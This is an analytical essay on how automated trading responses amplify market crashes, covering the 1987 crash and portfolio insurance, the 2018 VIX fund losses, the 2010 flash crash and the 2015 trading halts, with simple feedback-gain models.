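| Date | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales | Share of futures sales | Insurers' share sales in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | −95 | $0.53 billion | 14% | no figure |
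| 15 October | −57 | $0.97 billion | 19% | $0.26 billion |
| 16 October | −108 | $2.12 billion | 26% | $0.57 billion |
| 19 October | −508 | $4.04 billion | 43% | $1.75 billion |
| 20 October | +102 | $2.82 billion | 38% | $0.70 billion |

By Friday's close the market had dropped about 10%, so according to their models the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the rule and could see that the insurers still had more to sell. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices after the insurers had sold.

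On Monday morning so many sell orders arrived that many stocks did not open for up to an hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures seemed to be trading at a record discount to shares. Arbitrageurs responded to this discount by ordering share sales, then found that the stocks opened at far lower prices than the index had implied. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, which set off a rally that lasted about an hour. The *Final Report* (1988) of a futures exchange's own committee describes similar distortions at several other points in the two days. In *The Crash of 1987*, a participant's recollection, Bookstaber (2017) blames the combination of portfolio insurance and a futures market in Chicago that moved faster than the share market in New York.

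The insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally at around 11:40. By 2:00 p.m. futures had fallen another 14.5%, and the New York exchange's electronic order system had become so slow that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. This briefly helped share prices, because the arbitrageurs had been selling shares. But they had also been important buyers of futures, and without them futures sank to 20 points below the index. That discount made shares look expensive and discouraged buying. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

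Markets normally have some damping, because investors sell less when selling becomes expensive, and dealers see an opportunity in the higher price of their services. *Market opacity and fragility* (2025) argues that this mechanism stops working in crashes. Portfolio insurance is a clear example. Hayne Leland, an economist whose firm was the largest portfolio insurer, reviewed the crash for the British government in Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011). He estimates that the cost of selling futures rose more than a hundredfold when futures prices fell 10% below share prices. The insurers' algorithm did not account for this cost, at least initially.

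Portfolio insurance in 1987 was less automatic than a relay, in that people restrained it. Computers calculated the trades, but traders placed the orders, and Leland says that insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much on Monday as they managed to. His firm's trader feared that placing every required order would send the futures market "to zero", and was advised to hold back.

Tuesday provided something close to an experiment. Futures fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago exchange suspended trading. This cut off most of the insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing suggests that their selling mattered a good deal. However, the suspension also removed the cheap alternative to buying shares and hid the alarming discount from view, so the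 rally can't be credited to the insurers' absence alone. A series of companies then announced that they would buy back their own shares, and the market ended the day higher. (The commission went on to recommend coordinated trading halts, which American exchanges later adopted.)

### Why buyers might hold back

Conventional theory does not easily explain how the insurers could have moved prices so far. It assumes that investors have a settled opinion of what shares are worth, so even a small fall attracts many buyers. The insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures on Monday, roughly 0.2% of the value of the stock market. Leland calculated that a standard model would predict a fall of about 0.012%.

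Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, dropped the assumption that investors have settled opinions about share values. In their model, some investors have information about future value, and others try to infer it from the price. When the price falls, the less informed investors can't tell whether someone has learned bad news or a computer has followed a rule, so they lower their estimate of what shares are worth and no longer see a lower price as a bargain. With fewer buyers, the same sale moves the price further, and the additional fall triggers more sales by portfolio insurers.

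A simplified version needs only three quantities. Let b be the value of shares that buyers will absorb for each 1% fall, s the value that insurers sell for each 1% fall, and x the selling that starts the decline. The price settles after a fall of y% when purchases equal sales, by = x + sy, so

y = x/(b − s).

This is again the formula for the total response, with a gain of s/b. Suppose x is $5 billion and s is $1.5 billion. If buyers know that the selling is mechanical, they might absorb $10 billion for each 1% fall in price, and the market falls 0.6%. If they suspect bad news and absorb only $2 billion, the market falls 10%. If they absorb less than $1.5 billion, the gain exceeds 1 and the price drops to a much lower stable level, like the jump from 4 rioters to 100 in the bell-curve crowd. Gennotte and Leland found that such jumps can occur with relatively little hedging.

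Announcing the sales in advance should reduce their effect on the price, because buyers then have no reason to mistake them for a sign of bad news. In the model's worked example, the effect falls by almost 99%. Leland's real example is the Japanese government's sale of more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company Nippon T&T a year after the crash. This was about four times what the insurers had sold on 19 October, and it was all in one company. Everyone knew that the government was selling and that its motive was privatization, and the price barely moved.

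The comparison is too favorable to portfolio insurance, however. The Japanese government offered a known quantity on a known day, but an insurer can announce only a rule, under which the quantity sold depends on how far prices fall. If insurers announced their rule, buyers would know that the sales were not based on information about the value of stocks, but other traders would find it easier to sell before the insurers did. Some traders had already worked out the insurers' rule in October 1987, and their selling contributed to the decline, according to the Brady Commission.

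Ignorance about the extent of portfolio insurance may also have inflated prices before the crash. Insured funds buy as prices rise. In *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992) model a market in which investors mistake these purchases for a sign of good news. Prices climb too high, then fall when investors learn how much of the buying was mechanical. On this account, part of the crash was a correction, and earlier disclosure would have prevented the rise as well as the fall.

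A simpler explanation is that the dealers ran out of money. The specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York exchange, had at most $3 billion of buying power on Monday morning, against almost $21 billion of share sales that day. Prices should recover quickly from such a shortage, but they recovered only in part. The Dow regained its losses from Monday's final hour and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 on later days, well below Friday's close of about 2,250. A shortage of dealers' capital fits the quick rebound but not the lasting loss, which fits either the mistaken inference by investors that Gennotte and Leland describe or a genuine change of opinion about what shares were worth.

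### How much of the fall the selling explains

Leland once defended portfolio insurance by pointing to how small the sales were. In 1988, he and Rubinstein asked whether selling one share in every 500 could really lower the market by 20%. The economist Merton Miller made a similar point in 1991, and Brennan and Schwartz used a model to estimate that the effect of the sales was about a hundredth of the actual fall.

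Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) quote these arguments in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* and think all of them misjudge how the market as a whole absorbs a large order. (Kyle had worked on the Brady Commission's staff.) They measure time by the pace of trading instead of by the clock, and on that measure the whole market runs about 225 times faster than the market for a typical less-traded stock. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of such a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days, which would plainly depress its price.

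Between 14 and 20 October the insurers sold futures and shares worth $13.75 billion, or 0.63% of the value of the New York market. Under the conventional rule that selling 1% of the market lowers its price by 1%, these sales would have lowered prices by 0.63%. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that they lowered prices by about 17%. The market actually fell 32% from its opening on 14 October to its low on 20 October. If they are right, it would have fallen around 18% without the insurers' sales.

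The disagreement is about the feedback gain, which is the further percentage fall caused by the sales that each 1% fall triggers. During the first 10% of the decline, the models required at least $1.2 billion of sales for each 1% fall. The conventional rule implies that such sales would lower the price by another 0.05%, for a gain of 0.05. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate implies a gain of about 1.5, enough for a runaway fall. But over the whole decline, insurers actually sold only about $0.43 billion for each 1% fall, which reduces the gain implied by Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate to about 0.5. The backlog that frightened other traders may therefore also have prevented a runaway fall, because it consisted of sales that the models required but the insurers had not made.

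Their estimate makes it plausible that the insurers' sales were big enough to matter, but the method is too imprecise to establish that those sales caused half the fall. It is calibrated on orders in individual stocks from 2001 to 2005 and extrapolated to the whole market. For the 1929 crash it predicts a fall of 46%, when the actual fall was 25%. For a sudden drop in futures three days after the 1987 crash, when George Soros was selling, it predicts 6%, when the actual fall was 22%.

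### Markets with little or no portfolio insurance

The evidence hardest to explain by portfolio insurance comes from other countries. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell more than 20% that month. Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, yet the American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Severe declines began on 19 October in Asian markets other than Japan's, followed by Europe and then North America. *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* calls the similarity across countries "uncanny" and argues that it casts doubt on explanations specific to one country.

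Defenders of the insurance explanation can answer the point about timing, because the Asian markets fell on Monday after a record drop in New York. The Dow had lost about 10% between Wednesday and Friday, with insurers selling on each day. The Brady Commission considered a sympathetic decline abroad predictable, given the dominance of American shares. Investors in Hong Kong or Sydney could also have mistaken the American fall for a sign of bad news, like the uninformed investors in Gennotte and Leland's model. It is harder to explain why most other markets fell further than the American one, where the insurers were selling. Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, argue that portfolio insurance is the only plausible explanation for the sequence and size of events, but this seems too strong, because Roll's figures indicate that a market could fall 20% without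 portfolio insurance.

Robert Shiller surveyed investors soon after the crash, and Kyle and Obizhaeva report that most attributed it to the psychology of other investors. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller 1988) accordingly treated portfolio insurance as one of several investor fashions. The survey is a particular problem for Gennotte and Leland, because investors who blamed other people's psychology were not inferring bad news about companies. Leland replies that the press and investors searched desperately for such news, and that pension funds with money to spend held back for fear that somebody knew more than they did. Kyle and Obizhaeva object that the selling followed mechanical rules, and that people in the market had discussed the danger of a meltdown beforehand. Neither reply refutes the survey, but investors in an anonymous market could not see who was selling,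 so their opinions about the cause are weak evidence either way.

Mutual funds also sold heavily on Monday, some of them to repay customers who were withdrawing money. They sold more shares in New York than the portfolio insurers did, although the insurers sold much more in futures. In *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash*, Wigmore (1998) attributes the crash to panic selling by the public, foreigners and institutions in response to high share prices, rising interest rates and political disputes, and adds that portfolio insurance overwhelmed the specialists. The evidence best fits a mixed account like this, in which bad news and high prices started a worldwide fall and the insurers amplified it in the United States, perhaps roughly doubling it there if Kyle and Obizhaeva are close to the truth.

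### Leveraged funds and 5 February 2018

Pension funds mostly gave up portfolio insurance after 1987, but other investors still sell when prices fall and buy when they rise. Leland notes that banks that sell put options hedge with much the same trades. Funds that promise a fixed multiple of an index's daily return also trade this way.

Suppose a fund has assets A and promises m times the daily return r. It starts the day with an exposure of mA. By the close this exposure has grown to mA(1 + r), while the fund's assets have become A(1 + mr). To keep its promise the next day it needs an exposure of mA(1 + mr), so it must buy the difference:

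mA(1 + mr) − mA(1 + r) = (m² − m)rA.

A fund that delivers twice the index's daily return has m = 2, and an inverse fund, which gains when the index falls, has m = −1. For both, m² − m equals 2, so each must buy an amount equal to 10% of its starting assets after a 5% rise and sell that amount after a 5% fall. The funds' trades reinforce each other even though their investors have bet in opposite directions. When m is between 0 and 1, m² − m is negative. A fund that always keeps half its money in shares therefore sells after a rise and buys after a fall, which damps the movement.

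By early 2018, inverse funds on VIX futures had become a popular way to bet that the stock market would stay calm. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing. On 5 February the S&P 500 fell about 4% and the VIX more than doubled, from about 17 to 37. VIX futures rose, so the inverse funds had to buy them to reduce their exposure. Funds that offered twice the futures' daily return had to buy as well. These purchases pushed the futures higher, which increased the amount the funds still had to buy.

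The best-known inverse product, a Credit Suisse note with the ticker XIV, had held roughly $1.9 billion and lost about 96% of its value that day. Credit Suisse closed it later that month. A similar ProShares fund lost over 90%. With m = −1, XIV's 96% loss means that the futures it tracked had risen 96%. The formula then gives a required purchase of about $3.6 billion for XIV alone.

Anyone could have calculated these trades in advance, because the products published their size and their trading rule. The buying still had a large effect on prices, although such predictable buying would have little effect in Gennotte and Leland's model. This was probably because the market for VIX futures was small and much of the buying came within minutes around the close, when few traders had both the money and the time to take the other side.

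## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the market for American shares, much larger than the one the VIX funds overwhelmed in 2018, suffered a similar collapse. At 2:42 p.m. New York time the Dow was down about 300 points on the day. Five minutes later it was down almost 1,000 points, or 9%, and by 3:07 it had regained most of what it lost in those five minutes. Traders called this the flash crash, and the term now covers any very fast, deep fall in market prices, usually followed by a quick recovery.

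The main account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released in September 2010. The futures exchange records the trading accounts on both sides of every trade, so economists could later work out who was buying and selling in each second.

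### A sale tied to volume

Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt. In the E-mini, the most heavily traded future on the S&P 500, the value of waiting buy orders shrank from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned.

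The company set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The usual reasoning behind such a rule is that a busy market can absorb more selling. On 6 May the program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours in an earlier sale of similar size, when the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time.

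High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), identified 16 such accounts, which normally did about a third of all E-mini trading. The selling program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, but between 3 and 6 May these 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000, and the slower market makers never more than 1,500. Once the fast traders had bought roughly 3,300 contracts, they began selling too, and in the four minutes from 2:41 the price fell about 3%.

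Few investors wanted to buy futures and keep them, so the fast traders passed contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts in 15 seconds, about 37 times the average pace of the previous three days.

This passing back and forth raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the volume set the program's pace. Let V be the number of contracts traded in one minute, B the volume that would occur without the program, and k the number of times each contract it sells changes hands before reaching someone who keeps it. The volume in the next minute is then

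V′ = B + 0.09kV.

The gain of this loop is 0.09k. If k stays constant and the gain is below 1, the volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). With B at 20,000 contracts a minute and k at 1, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times (k = 5), the program sells about 3,300 a minute, though nobody wants more futures than before. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, the gain exceeds 1, and the selling accelerates until the program has nothing left to sell or something interrupts the loop.

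The regulators, too, concluded that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Liquidity is the ability to trade without moving the price much.

### From futures to single shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market, as they had in 1987, by selling either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. SPY also fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

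The sudden drop then triggered limits in the share market makers' own systems, many of which stop trading automatically when prices move too far so that staff can check what is happening. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had already lost and whether exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. The less informed buyers in Gennotte and Leland's model hold back for much the same reason. Some firms resumed trading at worse prices for customers, and others left the market.

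Sell orders kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders from small investors. Brokerage firms that usually fill such orders from their own holdings sent most of them to the exchanges instead. For some shares, the only buy orders left were one-cent placeholders that market makers had posted to meet a rule that they always quote a price. According to CME Group, the owner of the Chicago futures exchange, shares of the consulting company Accenture traded at $0.01 at 2:47:54.

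Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and exchanges later cancelled them. These trades became the best-known feature of the day, but over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

One safeguard failed because it covered only one exchange. At 2:45:52 the New York Stock Exchange suspended normal automatic trading in Procter & Gamble, but brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges that had fewer buyers and did not apply the same rule. The price kept falling until 2:47:15, when it reached $39.37, down from around $60. (Regulators later introduced halts that apply to a share on every exchange at once.)

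### The five-second pause

Futures had already begun to recover by then. At 2:45:28 Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange, had paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points, or about 0.6%, for the E-mini. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

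No news in those five seconds could have made American companies worth 5% more, so the recovery is hard to explain if the steep fall was a response to information. It is much easier to explain if responses were triggering one another and the pause interrupted them. But this was only one pause, and futures were by then cheap enough that buyers might have returned without it.

The table lists the main automated responders, with the signal that each one used.

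| Responder | Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's program | E-mini volume | Any trading in the previous minute | Sells futures at 9% of that volume |
| Fast traders | Own holdings and E-mini prices | Holdings near their usual maximum | Sell futures |
| Arbitrage programs | Gap between futures and share prices | A gap larger than the cost of trading | Buy futures and sell shares |
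| Share market makers' systems | Share prices and the firm's own risk | Limits set by each firm | Stop trading |
| Stop-loss orders | Price of one share | Level chosen by the investor | Sell that share |
| Stop Logic | E-mini price | A move of more than 6 points | Pauses futures trading |

In futures, a loop through the price ran alongside the volume loop. As prices fell, the fast traders' holdings lost value, so they sold, which lowered prices further. In shares, market makers closed the loop by withdrawing. When a market maker stops trading, it removes its buy orders, so each later sale moves the price further and past more limits and stop-loss levels, even though the market maker itself sells nothing. In the density rule, withdrawal increases *a*, the effect of one response on the signal.

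By 2:45:28, the E-mini had lost almost all the buy orders that could damp a fall in price. Fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the morning's level. Waddell & Reed's program alone, selling at its average pace up to then, would have used them up in about 23 seconds.

### Whether the order was large enough

The regulators said the 75,000-contract order started the chain of events, and the trading records partly support them. Kirilenko and colleagues counted the trades of investors who ended the day with much larger or much smaller positions. While the price was falling, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000, so without it the group's sales and purchases would have been nearly equal.

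The order's size alone does not explain the fall, however, because prices rose after the pause while the program kept selling. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at more than 7,000 a minute, compared with about 2,700 a minute during the fall. The program could sell faster into a rising market because buyers had come back.

The order was also small relative to total trading. CME Group told the SEC that 5.7 million of these contracts traded that day, 1.6 million of them in the hour from 2:00, so the order was 1.3% of the day's volume and under 5% of that hour's. CME Group had an interest in defending its markets, but the totals are not in dispute. Kyle and Obizhaeva's method, which attributes about half of the 1987 fall to portfolio insurance, predicts a drop of only about 0.6% for an order of this size. Futures fell more than 5% between 2:41 and the pause. If 0.6% was the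 order's direct effect, amplification made the fall more than eight times as large, which implies a gain of about 0.88. The method has missed other crashes by wide margins, so this gain is only a rough estimate, but the order could explain the fall without amplification only if the 0.6% prediction were far too low.

Critics also disputed how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that half its orders were of this kind and half were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the official report had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. The criticism seems too harsh on the report's sequence of events,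 which later research mostly kept, but it is fair on why this order did so much damage.

### Fast traders whose behaviour did not change

Kirilenko and colleagues compared, second by second, the change in the fast traders' holdings with current and recent price changes. While prices were collapsing, the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from that of the previous three days. Many people blamed the fast traders, often assuming that they had panicked or abandoned the market, but either should have changed this relationship. The slower market makers did change their behaviour, and fewer of them were trading.

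This is good evidence that the fast traders did not panic, but it does not rule out that they made the crash worse. The overvoltage relays in Spain also followed their normal rules, and made matters worse by doing so. Selling quickly whenever holdings grow too large does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but much more when there are almost none. In the minutes before the pause, the fast traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell considerably further.

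The test also averages over the whole falling phase, which lasted 808 seconds, so it could easily miss a change confined to the 15 seconds in which fast traders passed 27,000 contracts around, less than 2% of the phase. Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, so they could not tell whether fast traders had weakened the market by cancelling their waiting buy orders.

The same data point to a more specific mechanism. Just before buyers' best price dropped, fast traders did 55% of the selling that used up the last 100 contracts at the old price, compared with 34% at other times. Just after a drop, their share was 15%. They apparently recognized sooner than others that a price was about to change, and their sales used up the last buy orders at the old price sooner. These figures come from 3 to 5 May, when there was no crash, and the pattern on 6 May was similar, so this kind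 of fast selling needs other conditions, such as a large imbalance and few waiting buyers, to turn into a collapse.

Simulation is one way to separate these conditions. *Rock around the Clock*, or in full *Rock around the Clock* (2014), describes a model market with slow traders and fast ones, and counts a flash crash whenever the price falls at least 5% and recovers within 30 minutes. Such crashes occurred regularly with both groups present and never with slow traders alone. In this model fast traders are necessary, but the result depends on the rules that the modellers gave them, and it does not establish that fast traders were necessary in 2010. (Researchers have since added AI traders to simulated crashes of this size.)

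### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), in *A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the link between E-mini futures and SPY shares may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If arbitrage between the two stops, the futures market has to absorb a large sale alone.

On this account, futures should fall well below the value of the matching shares. The official figures do not clearly fit that prediction for most of the decline. From 2:41 to 2:45:27 the E-mini fell more than 5% and SPY more than 6%, and trading firms told regulators that they were still buying one and selling the other. The two prices may have separated for a few seconds near the low, but this would be hard to see in figures that cover several minutes. Such a gap would fit the 15 seconds before the pause, when fast traders could sell only to each other.

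The breakdown of arbitrage between futures and shares explains the later losses in single shares much better. Procter & Gamble was still falling 100 seconds after futures began to rise. Normally, arbitrageurs buying the cheap shares should have narrowed the gap with futures almost at once. Many had stopped because they did not trust the prices or expected exchanges to cancel the trades. Arbitrage had spread the fall in futures to shares for several minutes, but it had broken down by the time futures recovered.

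### Spoofing by Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation, including on the day of the crash. Sarao had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. On 6 May his program displayed offers to sell around $200 million of E-mini contracts slightly above the market price, and it moved or replaced them more than 19,000 times so that nobody would accept them. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

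False offers should depress prices while other traders can see them, and prices should tend to recover after they disappear. According to the prosecutors, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. His offers therefore could not have been pushing the price down at 2:45, though they may have discouraged buyers in the two hours before he switched the program off and left the market thinner when the large order arrived. Sarao had also been spoofing since 2009 without causing a comparable crash. His guilty plea establishes what he did, but not how much it contributed to the crash.

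### Order-flow toxicity and its critics

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) called orders of this kind toxic, and proposed that rising toxicity had driven market makers out before the crash. They measured it with VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. The method divides trading into n successive buckets, each containing the same number of contracts V, and compares sales with purchases in each one:

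VPIN = Σ|Vₛ − Vᵦ| / (nV)

Here Vₛ and Vᵦ are the volumes that sellers and buyers initiated in a bucket. For example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts with 600 sales and 400 purchases has an imbalance of 200, which contributes 0.2 to the average. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash. If the measure does detect danger that early, an exchange could use it to slow trading before market makers leave.

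Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) challenged this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that VPIN peaked only after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. What predictive power it had came mainly from its mechanical link to trading volume. The objection is serious because VPIN relies on estimates, based on price movements, of who started each trade, and errors in these estimates tend to grow in busy, volatile markets. Market makers may still have left because they feared better-informed sellers, as some told regulators, but VPIN is weak evidence that they did.

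These explanations are compatible, and they best explain different stages of the crash. Bad news, and perhaps Sarao's orders, reduced liquidity before 2:32. Waddell & Reed's program then supplied most of the net selling, fast traders and withdrawing market makers amplified it, and failed arbitrage prolonged the losses in individual shares. The evidence is much stronger for this order of events than for how much each one contributed.

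### Price jumps too fast for people

If interacting programs generally cause instability, smaller versions of the crash should be common. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for moves too fast for anyone to react to. They counted an event when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day. The statistical pattern of the events changed as their duration dropped below about a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice a danger and act. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this limit the market becomes a separate system in which only machines interact.

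However, a price can move very fast without any interaction. Suppose a seller sends one large market order for a share with few waiting buyers. The exchange matches it with the best buy order, then the next best, and so on, which can produce ten trades at falling prices within a millisecond. This is one response from one trader, so its gain is zero. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) reports that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the mini flash crashes studied. Fewer than 40% of the prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades, so most of these events also differed from the 2010 crash in their recovery.

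American trading rules may explain some of the other cases. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes these events mainly to the division of trading among many exchanges and to a type of order that sweeps through several of them at once. The rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so such an order could go on to trade at worse prices on one exchange without waiting for better ones to appear elsewhere. Changing the rules could reduce such jumps even if the number of programs stayed the same.

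Gao and Mizrach looked further back and found breakdowns in market quality in every year from 1993 to 2011, and 2010 was not exceptional. Part of that period came before fast trading became dominant. Simultaneous jumps in the prices of several shares may be a better place to look for interaction between trading systems, since a single order for one share cannot cause them directly. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites work by Fabrizio Lillo and co-authors that found these jumps becoming more frequent. Investigators would still need to rule out news that affected all the shares at once.

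The 18,520 events are good evidence that prices often move faster than people can intervene, but the count does not show how often one program's action triggered another's.

### Estimates of self-exciting trading

Filimonov and Sornette estimated the gain itself. Their estimate for 6 May peaked at 0.95. It was already abnormal at about 2:30, before Waddell & Reed started its program and while the pace of trading still resembled that of 27 April, their comparison day. This fits the decline in waiting buy orders during the day and suggests that the market had become fragile before the program began.

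The estimated gain of 0.95 applies to price changes in general, not only to selling that triggers more selling. Filimonov and Sornette counted every change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, regardless of size or direction, so a small rise after a fall counts as much as another fall. Fast traders passing contracts back and forth could therefore raise the estimate by causing many small price changes, even if the price showed no overall rise or fall.

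Filimonov and Sornette's data also recorded times only to the nearest second, and in one second of the crash the midpoint changed 194 times. They assigned such changes random times within each second. Tests on artificial data indicated that this caused little error overall, but it erases the order of events within a second, where programs respond to each other.

Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2013) disputed the larger claim, that the gain had risen as automated trading spread. The disagreement is about the function h, which describes how long one price change continues to trigger others. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that its influence fades exponentially,

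h(t) = gβe^(−βt),

so that it loses a constant fraction of its strength in each unit of time and soon becomes negligible. Hardiman and colleagues found that it fades much more slowly, roughly as 1/t^1.15 over the first quarter of an hour, with faint effects lasting for days. When they included these long delays, the gain was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011.

They attribute the apparent rise to the length of the measurement window. If half of all reactions once took longer than 30 minutes, a 30-minute window would miss them and the estimated gain would be too low. As traders reacted faster, more of the reactions would fall inside the window, and the estimate would rise without any change in the true gain.

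Filimonov and Sornette had anticipated a different objection, that busier trading alone might raise the estimate. They kept the number of price changes each day but randomized their times, and the high estimates disappeared. This answers the objection about busier trading but not the one about windows, because randomizing the times removes both fast and slow reactions.

In Filimonov and Sornette's tests of fit, the exponential model failed in only 0.12% of 10-minute windows, but in 12.6% of 30-minute windows and more than half of one-hour windows. They attributed the failures in longer windows to the normal rise and fall of trading during the day, which the model ignores, but slow-fading influence would also produce them. A gain of almost exactly 1 in every year is also suspicious, because it may reflect the bias from a drifting background rate.

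Both sides agree that reactions have become faster, which matters for anyone hoping to intervene, but they do not agree on what level of gain should cause alarm. The abnormal reading at 2:30 lay above the range that covers 95% of ordinary readings. Filimonov and Sornette updated their estimate every five minutes, or 81 times in a trading day, so about four readings should exceed that range even on an uneventful day.

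## Trading halts in August 2015 and January 2016

A trading halt, also called a circuit breaker, is an automatic pause in trading when a price moves beyond a set limit. During the crash of 6 May 2010, one such pause came just before prices recovered, and American exchanges introduced many more afterwards. A halt is itself an automated response, and it changes what traders can see and do. In New York on 24 August 2015 and in China in the first week of January 2016, halts probably added to the disorder they were meant to prevent.

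### How a halt interrupts a fall

While trading is stopped, the price cannot move, so one sale cannot trigger the next. Investors who need minutes rather than milliseconds have time to check the news and place orders. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

In the simplified version of Gennotte and Leland's model, the market fell 10% when buyers absorbed $2 billion of shares for each 1% fall (the quantity b). If a halt brings in enough buyers to double b, the fall is 2%. However, the waiting sell orders remain when trading resumes, and investors who expect a halt may sell sooner, which raises s, the further sales that each 1% fall triggers. If s rose from $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion and b stayed at $2 billion, the fall would double to 20%.

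In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare such price spirals to bank runs. They describe halts as the standard remedy, but say researchers have studied them too little and understand them poorly.

American share markets have two sets of halts. The market-wide rule stops all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes this rule in detail.

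The other rule, called limit up–limit down, applies to one security at a time. It sets a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that security for at least five minutes. Because the band follows the price, a share can lose 10% over an hour without triggering a pause. A fast rise triggers a pause just as a fast fall does.

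### 24 August 2015

Fears about China's economy had pushed share prices down before New York opened on Monday, August 24, 2015. The main account is an SEC staff research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. E-mini futures fell to their 5% limit, and the exchange paused trading in them from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had recovered past its opening price.

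Exchanges halted trading in single securities 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, compared with 39 times on a typical day, according to The Star's *NYSE calls for coordination among exchanges to ease volatility* (2016). SEC staff counted 1,058 of these halts in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like a share.

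Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, as it does for index futures. Arbitrageurs need current prices for the holdings, as the SEC's chair said in a speech covered by Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016). On 24 August many of those prices were missing or doubtful. Some shares were halted, and the New York Stock Exchange, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35.

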